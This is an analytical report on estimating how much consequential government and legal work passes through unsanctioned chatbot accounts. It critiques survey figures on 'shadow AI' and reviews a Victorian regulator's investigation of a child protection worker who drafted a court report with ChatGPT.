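# How Much Official and Legal Work Passes Through Unsanctioned Chatbots

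## What is being counted and why it is hard to count

Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, people in public offices, courts and law firms have used chatbots to draft, summarise and look things up. Some use tools that their institution chose and pays for, while others open free accounts themselves. Work done through unapproved tools and accounts is usually called "shadow AI", and it includes routine office tasks as well as work on which someone's liberty, family or income depends. Estimates of its extent rely on surveys, web logs, released chats, court records and leaks, most of which were created for other purposes.

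Suppose a child protection caseworker has a forty-page file and a report due by the afternoon. The caseworker copies the file into a free ChatGPT account, asks for a summary of the risks to the child, edits the answer and pastes it into the report. This example is hypothetical, but the child protection department of the Australian state of Victoria has had to deal with a similar case. An interviewee in *Fault Lines* (2026), a study of AI in UK local government, also described practitioners pasting sensitive child data into general-purpose chatbots.

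Only the caseworker knows both that an official used a chatbot and what for. The employer's network may have a record that a device visited ChatGPT's site, but only if the caseworker used office equipment, and such a record normally leaves out what the user typed. OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, has the file and the answer on its servers, but the account doesn't show the user's job title. The supervisor sees a finished report that reads well. The family may see the report too, and has no reason to suspect that a chatbot was used.

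### Where the lines run

Unsanctioned use means doing official work with a chatbot or account that the institution has not approved. The caseworker's summary counts, but asking the same account for a recipe does not, because cooking is not official work. A sanctioned tool is a chatbot that the institution has approved and provides under its own contract and settings, such as one that the department licensed for case files. A subscription that a team leader pays for with a personal card is not a sanctioned tool, even if the team leader is careful with the privacy settings.

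This report counts chatbot use as unsanctioned if nobody approved it, even where no rule forbids it. *Fault Lines* cites a 2025 consultation by the Local Government Association, the body that represents councils, in which only 3 percent of the councils that replied had banned generative AI tools outright on their devices. Mikalef, Medaglia and colleagues (2026), in *The adoption of Generative AI in EU public administrations*, drew on interviews in eight European administrations and describe policies on commercial tools as often absent, fragmented or unclear. One interviewee spoke of "grey area use".

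Tolerated use is unsanctioned use that managers know about and do not forbid, but that has no formal approval, logging or review. A study of blind and low-vision software professionals, *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), includes examples of both tolerated and concealed use. One participant, to whom other employees sometimes report, had "turned a blind eye" to those employees' AI use a few times and expected to keep doing so. Three others used a chatbot on a personal laptop so that their employer would not find out. The participants worked in software, but both kinds of use can also exist in a government office.

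Whether tolerated use counts depends on the definition. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) quotes an older definition of "shadow IT" as any hardware or software without formal approval from the IT department, and a literature review that defines it by covertness. *GenAI in the shadows* (Boucher, Tangi and colleagues) describes public employees who adopt AI on their own initiative, outside any organisational policy. *Shadow AI in government* (Butler, 2026) defines it as use without the IT department's "knowledge or approval". If a manager tolerates a team's use of ChatGPT without formally approving it, that use counts under a test of formal approval but probably not under a test of secrecy. Two surveys of "shadow AI" can therefore report different figures because they use different definitions, even if both are accurate.

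A consumer account is a free or individually paid account that belongs to a person and not to the institution. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* covers the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, which the company describes as "generally managed by individuals rather than institutions". An Enterprise account under a department's contract is not a consumer account. One person can hold both kinds. *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026) analysed messages from the individual ChatGPT accounts of people who also had a ChatGPT Business account. Mikalef and colleagues found that civil servants moved between official and external tools depending on convenience and the task, so a department that buys a good chatbot has not necessarily ended the use of personal ones. A consumer account can also be sanctioned, for example if a ministry formally allows free accounts for text that it has already published.

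Consequential work, finally, is work that informs a decision about someone's rights, liberty, family, money or benefits, or about a law, policy or public contract. The summary of risks to the child qualifies, but a notice about the office car park does not. This definition is wider than the one officials tend to use, because it covers the material behind a decision as well as the decision itself. One interviewee in *Fault Lines* did not want AI used for decisions on matters such as benefits payments or claims, which leaves open the summaries, chronologies and draft letters that the person deciding relies on. Socitm, a UK society for public-sector technology staff, gives drafting case notes in ChatGPT as an everyday example of shadow AI. A case note is not a decision, but it may be most of what the next decision-maker reads.

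### The quantity sought

With these terms the quantity can be written as a product:

C = N × p × t × c

N is the number of staff in the institution or profession under study, p is the share of them who use unsanctioned accounts for work, t is the average number of tasks each of those users takes to such an account in a month, and c is the share of those tasks that are consequential. The product of these factors, C, is the number of consequential tasks taken to unsanctioned accounts per month. Dividing C by all the consequential tasks the same staff carry out in a month, with or without a chatbot, gives the share of such work that passes through unsanctioned chatbots. That total needs a separate estimate, because offices tend to count cases and documents, and a single case can contain dozens of tasks.

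Each factor is easy to confuse with something similar. The usual substitute for p is the share of staff who use any AI at work. In *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?*, Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues (2026) asked public sector workers whether they used AI and whether their organisation had adopted it. Subtracting the second share from the first does not reliably give the share of workers whose use is unsanctioned, because a worker in an organisation that has adopted AI may still use a personal account, and a worker who reports no adoption may have a manager's written permission or may not know what the organisation has bought.

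The difficulty in measuring t is choosing the unit. A task here means one piece of work, such as a summary, a letter or a search for precedents, however many prompts it takes. Chin and Richmond count messages, and point out that a message is not an hour of work or a completed project. If the caseworker sends thirty prompts to finish one report, the message count rises by thirty but the task count rises by one.

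The value of c should be the consequential share of all users' tasks taken together, not the average of each user's share. If one user has ninety trivial tasks a month and another has ten consequential ones, c is a tenth. Averaging the two users' shares, zero and one, gives a half, and the formula then returns fifty consequential tasks instead of ten. Broad task labels do not help much in estimating c. Esnaashari and colleagues offered respondents categories such as writing or reviewing reports, and a report may concern a child at risk or the cost of printer ink.

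### Touching a task and changing a decision

C is the number of tasks in which a chatbot was used, whether or not it changed the decision. *Fault Lines* describes a social worker who used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment, read the result and found that it had "called out something completely different". Because the social worker noticed, the decision did not change. The interviewee who told the story thought that the person concerned might otherwise have received the wrong care plan. The task would have added one to C even if the social worker had signed the summary unread.

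Counting changed decisions would require knowing what the official would have decided without the chatbot, and hardly any of the available evidence bears on that. Even a complete chat history ends with the chatbot's reply, and Chin and Richmond acknowledge that they do not observe whether anyone used the output or whether a specialist reviewed it. Although a chatbot can change a decision only by touching some task, C is not an upper limit on the number of decisions affected, because a single task can feed many decisions. For example, a template for refusal letters, drafted once in a free account, may go out hundreds of times.

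Disclosure is a separate reason to count tasks. When a caseworker pastes a child's file into a chatbot for a summary, the child's history leaves the department's control, whether or not the summary is accurate.

### What each kind of evidence can reach

N comes from staffing figures, but the other three factors have to come from several partial sources. A survey can yield p, if its questions separate personal accounts from approved tools, and a rough t based on respondents' memory. A web log, the institution's record of which sites its devices visited, can help estimate p and t for office equipment, but not c. A chat history, the saved text of prompts and replies, is the best source for c and can supply t for the people whose chats have been disclosed, but it doesn't show how many of their colleagues do the same. Traces in finished documents, such as a citation to a case that does not exist,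 prove individual instances of chatbot use and so give a minimum for the total, though an approved tool could have left the same trace. Providers' studies measure messages and topics over very large samples, which helps estimate t and the mix of tasks for users in general, but not for officials. A leak can show that a certain kind of consequential work reaches chatbots, but it can't give a rate because the population it came from is unknown.

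Sources disagree about how much chatbot use a web log catches. Canale and Soulis write that anyone who monitors web traffic can see chatbot use in a browser, whereas AI agents, programs that act on the user's machine, are much harder to detect. Butler, drawing on an analysis by the software company Zylo, warns that shadow AI often runs inside platforms the institution has already approved, where ordinary network monitoring has little to flag. Both can be right, since they have different tools in mind. When a caseworker uses a chatbot on a personal phone with its own data connection, the office has no log of it.

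### Why those who know do not tell

The caseworker could clear up most of this by answering a question truthfully, but has several reasons not to. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) found in experiments that observers judged people who used AI at work more harshly. The comparison was with people who had asked a colleague or used other software, as the same researchers explain in the Fuqua School of Business podcast *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?* A study of consultants, *Hidden Generative AI Use in Consulting*, found that anxiety about disclosure and fear of seeming less competent were the strongest predictors of concealment. That second result is a correlation, and neither study focused on officials. An official who has pasted a confidential file into a chatbot risks embarrassment and possibly a disciplinary hearing.

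The best-known attempt to measure unreported AI use comes from research on students. About 60 percent said they used AI, but they estimated that about 90 percent of their peers did, according to the University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use?* The two figures should roughly match, since both should describe the same population. When the researchers asked another group of students to explain the gap, they cited shame and worry about looking incapable. Alex Imas, one of the researchers, argues in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025) that the true figure is closer to 90 percent, though he grants that nobody had access to data on students' actual use. Students may also exaggerate how much their peers use AI, so 90 percent is better treated as a plausible upper limit than as a corrected measurement.

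Imas expects the opposite bias where an employer encourages AI, with people overstating their own use. Staff at an agency that promotes its own chatbot might then overstate their overall AI use and understate their use of personal accounts in the same survey.

Survey researchers can make awkward answers safer to give. In a list experiment, for example, respondents report only how many statements on a list are true of them, not which ones. *The Social Desirability Atlas*, a review of such methods, warns that they can confuse respondents or make the subject seem more sensitive. They also can't fix a question that measures the wrong thing. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) presented paid survey-takers with a statement about AI help, both directly and within lists, and noted that its wording covered any such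 help, permitted or not.

Staff are probably more willing to disclose chatbot use for some tasks than for others. Apolitical's *Shadow AI in government* relays an account in which people choose covert use when its benefits outweigh the perceived risks of disclosure. If so, staff will admit more readily to polishing an email than to summarising a child's file, and self-reports will understate c as well as p. Managers who tolerate the practice also have a reason not to record it, because a written record would oblige them to approve it or stop it.

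Providers hold the text but mostly cannot tell whose work it is. Chin and Richmond knew their users' occupations only because those people had entered a department and role when signing up for ChatGPT Business. They dropped anyone who had not, and none of their eight occupation groups is government. A caseworker with only a free account would not have been in the sample. Privacy rules further limit what researchers can see. Chin and Richmond used automated classifiers to sort messages, as did *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, and no person read the raw conversations in either study. For OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT use, an outside vendor held the data for the employment analysis, and researchers could run only pre-approved queries that returned aggregates, according to a Harvard summary.

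These limits protect users and the family described in the file. A classifier could perhaps still recognise a child protection report from its content. But the child's mother or her solicitor might paste the same report into the same kind of account to ask what it means, and the document would not show whether the user was an official at work.

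## Surveys of public servants

Most of the percentages that newspapers and software vendors quote about shadow AI in government come from surveys. Asking staff should be the most direct way to measure p, the share who use unsanctioned accounts for work, but few pollsters ask that question. Most ask whether people use AI at work at all, which gives an upper bound on p because it also counts approved use. Fewer ask about unsanctioned tools, personal logins or use that a manager doesn't know about, and a person can truthfully answer yes to one of these questions and no to the others.

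### How many use AI at all

Even the ceiling depends heavily on who runs the survey and who responds, as four surveys of public employees in the United States illustrate. For *AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, Giesecke (2024) asked staff of state and local governments, school districts and colleges, "Do you use AI for work tasks?" Esnaashari and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and counted anyone who had ever used AI in the job. Gallup counted people who use AI at least a few times a year, according to the trade publication Smart Cities Dive. The consultancy Public First produced the fourth survey, *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026), for a think tank, the Center for Data Innovation, with Google as sponsor.

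| Survey of US public employees | When | Share using AI at work |
|---|---|---|
| Giesecke | by October 2024 | 26% |
| Esnaashari and colleagues | March 2025 | 74% (70% for generative AI) |
| Gallup | last quarter of 2025 | 43% |
| Public First | November–December 2025 | at least 55% |

The last figure comes from two Public First results: 76 percent of its US respondents use AI in their personal lives, and 72 percent of those also use it at work. That makes 55 percent, not counting anyone who uses it only at work. Gallup surveyed in the same quarter and found 43 percent. Public First had about 300 US respondents, and a random sample of that size falls within six points of the true figure 95 percent of the time, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

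Esnaashari and colleagues found far more use than Gallup did more than half a year later. Some of the difference comes from their definition, which includes people who had used AI and given it up, 11 percent of their full sample. Much of the rest probably comes from who answered. The researchers concede that Prolific's members may be more at ease with technology than other public servants, and they did not weight the results. Their tables also allow a check on the effect of age. Generative AI use in the sample fell from 77 percent among people under 30 to 56 percent among those over 60, and 41 percent of respondents in EU countries were under 30, against 12 percent in the UK. If each age group used AI at its sample-wide rate, the difference in ages alone would put the EU four or five points above the UK. The reported gap was ten points, with 65 percent in the EU and 55 percent in the UK.

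When a pollster repeats the same question, the change over time is more reliable than the level. Gallup's 43 percent was up from 17 percent in the second quarter of 2023, and the share using AI daily or several times a week rose from 10 to 21 percent. In the UK, Bright, Enock and colleagues surveyed 938 people in health, education, social care and the emergency services for the Alan Turing Institute in November 2023. *Generative AI is already widespread in the Public Sector* (2024) reports that 22 percent of them were using generative AI. Esnaashari and colleagues present their own 55 percent as a rise from that figure, but they covered more professions the second time.

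Staff whose work most often has serious consequences reported little use of AI in the early surveys. In Giesecke's results, 13 percent of judges and judicial staff, 9 percent of case and social workers, 6 percent of corrections officers and 4 percent of law enforcement staff used AI for work. The Hoover Institution, where Giesecke works, concluded that these groups had not adopted AI "systematically". In the 2023 British survey, 11 percent of social care staff and 12 percent of emergency workers used generative AI.

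Those figures are now out of date, and they were uncertain even when new because the samples were small. Giesecke had just over a thousand responses from more than twenty kinds of job, or about fifty per job on average, so 4 percent of a typical group would be about two people. By March 2025, 49 percent of the social welfare and housing staff in Esnaashari and colleagues' sample reported using generative AI, and many of those users used it for meeting minutes. For the courts, the surveys of judges discussed later are a better guide. Even in 2024, some consequential work was done in jobs where AI use was more common. In Giesecke's survey, 44 percent of procurement staff used AI, and the common tasks that respondents described included drafting contracts and policy documents.

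### Asking about tools nobody approved

Thomson Reuters, which sells information and software to lawyers, accountants and governments, asked the question that comes closest to measuring unsanctioned use. Its *Future of Professionals Report 2026* (2026) draws on a survey of 1,816 people in 62 countries, conducted in March and April 2026. Of these, 34 percent admitted to "using AI tools their organization hasn't sanctioned, in ways it can't see". Butler, who works for the company's research institute, puts the figure for government professionals at about 27 percent.

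The company surveyed people in law, tax, audit, accounting, compliance, risk and global trade, so its "government professionals" are people who do such work in government departments, not teachers, police officers or caseworkers. The company's note on the research gives the size of the whole sample but not of the government group. If a tenth of the respondents worked in government, the 27 percent figure would have a sampling error of six or seven points either way, about as large as the gap between it and the 34 percent for all respondents.

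The wording also combines two conditions, that the organisation has not approved the tool and that it cannot see the use. If respondents had to meet both, a government lawyer whose manager knowingly tolerates their use of a personal ChatGPT account would have answered no. Such use is still unsanctioned, so leaving it out would make the figure too low.

Public First's index has produced larger and more frequently quoted numbers, but they cover only what it calls "enthusiastic AI workers" in "low-enablement environments", meaning workplaces with poor access to approved tools and support. In this group, 64 percent use personal logins and 70 percent use AI for work tasks without their manager knowing. Public First publishes the two percentages without the size of the group. If, for illustration, a third of the 3,335 respondents had such workplaces and a quarter of those were enthusiastic users,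 the group would number 278, and those using AI without their manager knowing would make up less than 6 percent of the sample.

Public First's *Methodology* explains that the analysts gave each respondent a separate enablement score, so a "low-enablement environment" reflects one person's answers rather than an inspection of an agency. Public First also describes enablement as covering whether people use workplace tools "rather than personal or shadow systems". If an answer about personal logins lowered a respondent's score, a high rate of personal logins in the low-enablement group is partly a result of how respondents were sorted.

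In Public First's *Public Sector AI Adoption* factsheet on India, over 70 percent of 289 public servants had "at least once" used AI without their manager knowing, and a similar share had used a personal account to reach AI tools their employer did not provide. In Germany, most of the 315 respondents had never done either. However, more than a third of them had never used AI at work, so if Public First put these questions to everyone, most of the Germans who did use AI may still have done so.

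Public First attributes shadow use to a lack of approved tools, but India and Germany don't fit that explanation well. In India, 63 percent of respondents said their organisation had invested in AI tools, compared with 30 percent in Germany, yet Indian respondents reported more concealed use. Public First thinks unclear rules in Germany discourage people from using AI at all. Two countries are too few to settle the matter, but the number of people who use AI may affect concealed use as much as what the employer provides.

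Counting everyone who has used a chatbot "at least once" also groups someone who tried one on a single afternoon two years ago with someone who uses one for every case file. Use that a manager does not know about may still be approved. An official may use the department's licensed assistant every day and never mention it to the manager.

People who repeat the numbers tend to omit that they cover only enthusiastic users. A Euronews report, *Which countries are the worst and best in the public sector AI...* (Min, 2026), attributes the 70 percent to employees who "actively use AI" in organisations with limited guidance. Kiteworks' *Shadow AI Crisis* goes further, applying both percentages in its key takeaways to all public servants in agencies without approved tools, though the correct description appears lower on the same page. Kiteworks sells security software, which it recommends there as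 a remedy.

### Public tools in Canada, self-initiated use in New Zealand

The Canadian firm of the consultancy KPMG surveyed 349 public servants between 10 July and 14 August 2025 and asked the users which kind of tool they relied on. Some 48 percent used AI tools for work. Of these users, 50 percent relied on publicly available tools, 33 percent on private tools that their employer provided, and 17 percent on both. KPMG led with the finding that half of the users rely on public tools, and a hurried reader could easily take that as half of all public servants. The shares of all respondents are:

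- public tools only: 0.48 × 0.50 = 24 percent
- both kinds: 0.48 × 0.17 = 8 percent
- employer's tools only: 0.48 × 0.33 = 16 percent

About a quarter of the respondents therefore used only public tools, and about a third used them at least some of the time. The second figure is more useful for estimating p, because someone with both an approved tool and a personal account can put a sensitive file into either.

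Neither figure measures unsanctioned use, because a "publicly available" tool is one that anyone can get, whether or not their employer allows it. In its US results, Public First counts publicly available tools among those people can reach through their organisation. Bans also seem uncommon in the Canadian sample. Of the 52 percent who did not use AI, 12 percent said their employer prohibited it, or 6 percent of all respondents. If everyone answered honestly, unsanctioned use of public tools in this sample cannot exceed the 32 percent who use them, and it is lower by however many had permission.

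KPMG's survey also allows a rough guess at t, the number of tasks per user per month. Of the users, 17 percent used AI daily or on every project, 37 percent a few times a week, 21 percent a few times a month, and the rest less regularly. If the first three groups used it on twenty, twelve and three occasions a month, and the rest once or not at all, the average is between eight and nine. This probably underestimates the number of tasks, since some occasions will include several. The figure also covers approved and unapproved tools together.

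The Public Service Association, a New Zealand trade union, surveyed 900 of its members. The NZ Herald reported that 94 percent described their use of AI as self-initiated. The alternative was use "required as part of a work process", so the 94 percent would also include any members who chose to use an approved assistant. The MissionSquare Research Institute surveyed about 2,000 US state and local government employees. According to ICMA, an association of local government managers, teams in that survey tended to start using AI without a mandate from the leadership, which does not mean they lacked permission.

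Fifty-eight percent of the New Zealand members also said that nobody had told them what information they must not upload to public AI platforms. Only 7 percent said they used AI or automated decision-making to inform decisions. This is one of the few survey results relevant to c, the consequential share of tasks, but it combines chatbots with older automated systems and counts people rather than tasks. A member who used a chatbot to summarize a case history for a colleague's decision might well have answered no.

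### The Dutch 55 percent

A 2025 press release from the Dutch cloud company Uniserver, *Helft van de Gemeentemedewerkers Gebruikt AI op eigen Initiatief* ("Half of municipal employees use AI on their own initiative"), reported that 55 percent of Dutch municipal employees use AI tools at work. An English-language news site covered the figure in October 2025 under the headline *Over half of municipal workers are using AI, but policy is lagging behind*.

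It is based on a survey of IT decision-makers in Dutch organisations, not of municipal employees. The research agency Motivaction questioned 1,023 of these decision-makers between 13 and 22 August 2025, and 78 of them worked in government. Uniserver gives these numbers at the end of the release and calls the group large enough for a meaningful analysis. Elsewhere, the release describes the respondents as working for municipalities "and semi-governmental organizations", so perhaps not all 78 worked for a municipality.

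For a random sample the usual margin of error, at the 95 percent level, is 1.96 times the standard error:

1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 / 78) ≈ 0.11

The 55 percent, about 43 people, could thus stand for anything from 44 to 66 percent. The larger problem is that the respondents were IT decision-makers reporting on other people. If 55 percent of them said that employees in their organisation use AI on their own initiative, the result describes organisations, not staff. With organisations of equal size, the same result could mean that 5.5 percent of employees do this (a tenth of the staff in each organisation where it happens) or that 55 percent do (all of the staff there).

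IT managers are also an unreliable source on unsanctioned chatbot use. Canale and Soulis cite a review of 107 studies of shadow IT, which concluded that chief information officers vastly underestimate its extent. The true share of Dutch municipal workers who use unsanctioned chatbots could therefore just as easily be above 55 percent as below it.

Uniserver's release also describes the 55 percent as working without formal guidelines, but reports that 55 percent of municipalities have a policy on AI. If both figures count the same respondents, at least 10 percent of them must have reported both the use and a policy, so not all of the use was without guidelines. The news story repeated the two claims in consecutive paragraphs.

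### Which way the errors run

Concealment lowers the reported figures. Interviewees in *Fault Lines* spoke of British council staff using ChatGPT "secretly", and such staff have a reason to keep quiet in a survey too, especially one from their employer. In the 2023 British survey, Bright and colleagues found that 22 percent of respondents used generative AI and 45 percent knew of its use in their area of work. If users were spread evenly, a person with nine close colleagues would have an 89 percent chance of having at least one user among them (1 − 0.78⁹). The gap between 89 and 45 percent suggests that many users weren't telling their colleagues. It may also have innocent causes, since users cluster in some professions and people don't discuss every tool they use.

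Vague survey wording mostly makes the figures overstate unsanctioned chatbot use. "AI" includes face recognition and risk scoring as well as ChatGPT, "self-initiated" includes approved tools, and "ever" includes people who stopped. The direction of the error is harder to judge for questions about permission, because many respondents do not know the rules. Public First found that about two in five of its 345 UK respondents were unsure what they were allowed to use AI for, and half of Giesecke's respondents did not know whether their organisation had any policy to limit the risks. Such respondents have to guess whether their use is sanctioned, which lowers the figure if they assume that silence means consent and raises it if they assume that everything needs approval.

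The way people enter a sample tends to raise reported use of AI. Public First and Esnaashari and colleagues both relied on people who sign up to answer online surveys for money, and these people spend more time online than most. Giesecke's survey may have attracted people interested in its subject. Its web page, Stanford University's *Explores AI adoption in the public sector across the United States*, invites public employees to report their use and perception of AI, and someone who has never used a chatbot has less reason to accept. KPMG looked for leaders and senior professionals, partly among its own clients. In Esnaashari and colleagues' sample, 77 percent of supervisors used generative AI, against 62 percent of other staff. People who know they are breaking a rule may decline to take part, however, which would lower the figure for unsanctioned use.

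Sponsors have interests too. Google sells AI tools to governments, Uniserver sells private AI hosted in the Netherlands, KPMG advises on AI policy, and Thomson Reuters markets its own product as "fiduciary-grade", the quality that Butler says government tools need. All four benefit if readers believe that staff want AI badly and that employers provide too little of it. The union's interest is in training and a say for its members. None of this shows that anyone altered an answer. A sponsor's interest can more easily affect which figure goes into the headline, for example 70 percent of a subgroup instead of a lower figure for everyone. Thomson Reuters, to its credit, published a government figure below its overall one.

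The same survey can overstate the share of public servants who use AI and understate the share who use unsanctioned tools. Paid panels, broad definitions and interested volunteers inflate the figure for overall use, while concealment and refusal reduce the share who admit to unsanctioned use.

### People who admit to hiding it

A much larger survey provides a partial check on how common concealment is. In 2025, KPMG and the University of Melbourne surveyed 48,000 people around the world, most of them outside government. Canale and Soulis report that 58 percent of employees regularly used AI at work, 44 percent admitted using it in ways that broke their organisation's policies, and 61 percent had avoided revealing when they used it. The last figure is larger than the share of regular users, so it is presumably a percentage of users, not of all employees. If the 44 percent is also a percentage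 of users, about 35 percent of all employees hid their use at some point and about 26 percent broke a policy.

The 26 percent is close to Thomson Reuters' 27, but the two measure different behaviour. An employee can break a policy by giving an approved tool data that the rules exclude, and can use an unapproved tool where there is no policy. The figures on tools are easier to compare. Seventy percent of AI users in the global study used free public tools and 42 percent used tools from their employer, with some using both. In KPMG's Canadian survey, the shares were 67 and 50 percent. On this evidence, public servants who use AI turn to public tools about as often as other employees do.

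The 61 percent of users who hid their use from someone at work disclosed it to the researchers, so the figure does not measure how many people hide their use from surveys as well. It therefore cannot be used to correct the 27 percent of government professionals who admit to using unsanctioned tools, for example by treating them as the visible 39 percent of a real total of 69 percent. But because so many users hide their use at work, a manager who asks a team directly should expect to hear of much less use than an outside pollster would.

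The most relevant evidence on what people hide is a 2024 Microsoft and LinkedIn survey of 31,000 people. Canale and Soulis report that 52 percent of those who used AI at work were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks. Microsoft sells a workplace chatbot, and the respondents were not mainly officials. But if public servants share that reluctance, surveys of them are most likely to miss AI use on their most important tasks.

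## The Victorian child protection department: web logs and a file review

Surveys depend on what staff are willing to admit. The Department of Families, Fairness and Housing in Victoria, Australia, had to look for chatbot use in its own records after one of its child protection workers used ChatGPT to draft a court report in 2023. The department searched its web logs, had senior staff reread 796 case files, and emailed the people whose visits to ChatGPT it had found. The Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), the state's privacy regulator, published the results in September 2024 in *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker*.

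### The court report

The case concerned a young child whose parents faced charges over sexual offences, though not against the child. The department judged the risk to the child unacceptable, and the Children's Court made interim orders removing the child from the parents' care. To obtain a final order, the department had to file a protection application report, in which a worker assesses the risks to the child and what the parents can provide. The court uses the report to decide whether the child needs protection and what kind of order to make.

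The worker drafted this report with ChatGPT around September 2023. The report recorded that the father had used a child's doll for sexual purposes, but elsewhere it listed the same doll in the parents' favour, as one of the "age-appropriate toys" they had provided. The worker's team manager reviewed and approved the report, and it went to the court. About a week later, on the day of a further hearing, one of the department's lawyers read it, noticed odd language and a weak risk assessment, and suspected that the worker had used ChatGPT. The department withdrew the report, filed a replacement and told the people affected. According to OVIC, the errors did not change any decision that the department or the court made about the child.

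The worker, who later resigned, admitted using ChatGPT but denied giving it any personal information, claiming to have removed names and identifying details first. OVIC concluded, on the balance of probabilities, that the worker had entered personal information. Names appeared often in the passages that looked machine-written, and colleagues said the worker had typed in client names when showing them how to use ChatGPT. OVIC also doubted that someone using a chatbot to save time would have removed every name and then put them all back. This reasoning is sound, but it remains an inference, because the evidence OVIC lists includes audit logs, extracts from court reports and correspondence, but no chat history. Nobody could check what the worker had typed, even though the document was known and the worker had admitted using ChatGPT.

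The worker also admitted using ChatGPT for notes in the client database, letters to clients and two court reports, and said regular use had lasted about a month. Colleagues said the team had known about it for three or four months, possibly longer. These accounts can both be true if the worker started with occasional use, but the worker was already facing an inquiry when giving the shorter estimate. An anonymous survey could not have checked that estimate against colleagues' accounts. None of those colleagues admitted using ChatGPT themselves.

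### Nearly 900 visitors

The department analysed its audit logs for July to December 2023 to find out how widespread the practice was. Nearly 900 employees, almost 13 percent of a workforce of about 7,000, had opened the ChatGPT website on a department device.

For the people it covers, this count is more reliable than a survey answer because it doesn't depend on memory or honesty. But the logs held no prompts or replies, and the count includes anyone who opened the page once out of curiosity. It also leaves out private phones, home computers and every chatbot other than ChatGPT. The 13 percent figure could therefore be higher or lower than the actual share using chatbots for work.

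Some of the visits may have been sanctioned. The department had no specific rules on generative AI until 25 October 2023, when it issued guidance that allowed staff to use public tools as long as they entered nothing personal, classified or otherwise sensitive. Someone who used ChatGPT to reword a public notice in November was probably following the rules, though the same request in August would have had no approval. The published figure combines visits from before and after the guidance.

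The count of 900 also combines all jobs in the department, whose work extends well beyond child protection. OVIC gives no breakdown, so the number of child protection workers among the 900 is unknown. OVIC also does not report how often each person returned to the site. If the logs recorded return visits, they could have given a rough upper limit on t, the monthly number of tasks per user, for use of ChatGPT on office equipment.

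In the British survey of November 2023, 11 percent of social care staff reported using generative AI, which is close to the Victorian figure. The similarity is weak evidence for either number, because surveys and web logs have different sources of error and their results could match by chance.

### Reading 796 case files

The file review came closer to consequential work than the web logs did. The department had senior child protection staff use the practice manual to check every child protection case that the worker's unit had handled in a twelve-month period. It was worried about both chatbot use in the unit and the thoroughness of the unit's risk assessments and interventions. The reviewers were looking for closed cases that might need further action for either reason, and were not trying to estimate the rate of chatbot use.

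Of the 796 cases, 100 (12.6 percent) contained signs that someone might have used ChatGPT. The documents included court reports, case notes, case plans and risk assessments, all of which can inform decisions about a child. The signs included sophisticated or overly positive language, American spelling, unusual terms, factual errors, references that made no sense, and unusual proposals for intervention.

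OVIC reproduces three extracts, which vary in how strongly they suggest that a chatbot was used. One describes a woman's "unwavering dedication" to a child's wellbeing, a phrase few caseworkers would use in a risk assessment. Another describes a dirty house at length, with "trash cans" and a musty "odor". A spell-checker could account for the American spelling, but an Australian would normally write "bins". The remaining extract, which a competent worker could have written without help, reports that two parents communicate well and that the mother will watch the children's behaviour closely.

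The reviewers told OVIC that they often could not tell whether inappropriate content came from ChatGPT or from the poor practice they had already identified in the unit, and that they sometimes reached different conclusions. Several of the signs fit either explanation. For example, a risk assessment with wrong facts and an odd recommendation may come from a chatbot or from an overworked person who did not read the file.

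How far the 100 flagged cases are from the true number depends on two error rates that nobody measured. Let x be the true share of cases with chatbot text, h the share of those cases that reviewers catch, and e the share of the other cases that they flag by mistake. Then:

share flagged = x × h + (1 − x) × e

Different error rates could produce the same 100 flags, as two invented examples show. If the reviewers caught half of the chatbot cases and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the others, the true share would be about 17 percent, or 134 cases. If they caught 80 percent and wrongly flagged 10 percent of the others, it would be under 4 percent, or 29 cases. When chatbot use is rare, even a modest rate of false alarms can account for most of the flags.

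The department could have estimated e by mixing in files that the same unit completed before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, because any flag on those files would almost certainly have been a mistake. It could also have had two people read each file separately and recorded how often they agreed. OVIC's report describes neither check.

Expert reading has one advantage over statistical methods, which estimate the machine-written share of a whole collection of texts. An expert can notice that a document makes no sense as casework. The strongest clue in the court report was its contradictory account of the doll, which OVIC considered too inappropriate for a human practitioner to have written. But the team manager, also an experienced reader, approved the report. Experts are also less likely to catch careful users than careless ones, because a worker who asks for Australian spelling and plain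 sentences, then corrects the facts, leaves few of the signs on the department's list.

Even if all 100 flags were correct, the number of tasks done with ChatGPT and the number of people using it would be unknown, because OVIC does not report how many documents looked suspicious in each flagged case or how many of those cases belonged to the worker who had confessed. If most did, the review mainly documented one person's habit, but if the cases were spread across the unit, several people were using ChatGPT without admitting it.

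The 12.6 percent figure is not a reliable estimate for the whole department, because the department chose this unit knowing that it had one regular user and having doubts about the unit's practice. Other units may have had less chatbot use, or just as much with fewer traces if their users wrote more carefully. The nearly identical percentage from the web logs does not support the figure, because it is a share of employees rather than of one unit's cases, and a single employee can account for many cases.

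OVIC asked for a sample of the flagged documents, and the department supplied nine. From these, OVIC concluded that staff had probably used ChatGPT for more documents than the one court report and had probably entered personal information when they did. It agreed with the department that the damage to the risk assessments was less severe than in the original case. The report does not explain how the department chose the nine, so readers cannot infer from them what share of the other 91 flags were correct.

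The department drew a milder conclusion. Its secretary, Peta McCannon, wrote to OVIC in September 2024 that this was "an isolated incident" and that the use of generative AI was not prolific. The first claim is hard to accept because the worker had admitted using ChatGPT for two other court reports. The second depends on what "prolific" means, but OVIC reviewed the same records and called such use "reasonably common" across the department. McCannon also cited the report as confirming that ChatGPT had not affected any decision in the wider set of cases. In the relevant paragraph, the reviewers wrote only that they had found no other instance with the same potential impact on the assessment of risk, so smaller effects remain possible.

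### Ten replies

In April 2024 the department's chief information officer emailed the nearly 900 people in the logs and asked them for examples of "the constructive and safe use of GenAI in the department's work". Ten replied. They mentioned translation, study, finding resources, getting explanations, and writing documents, essays and an Outlook macro.

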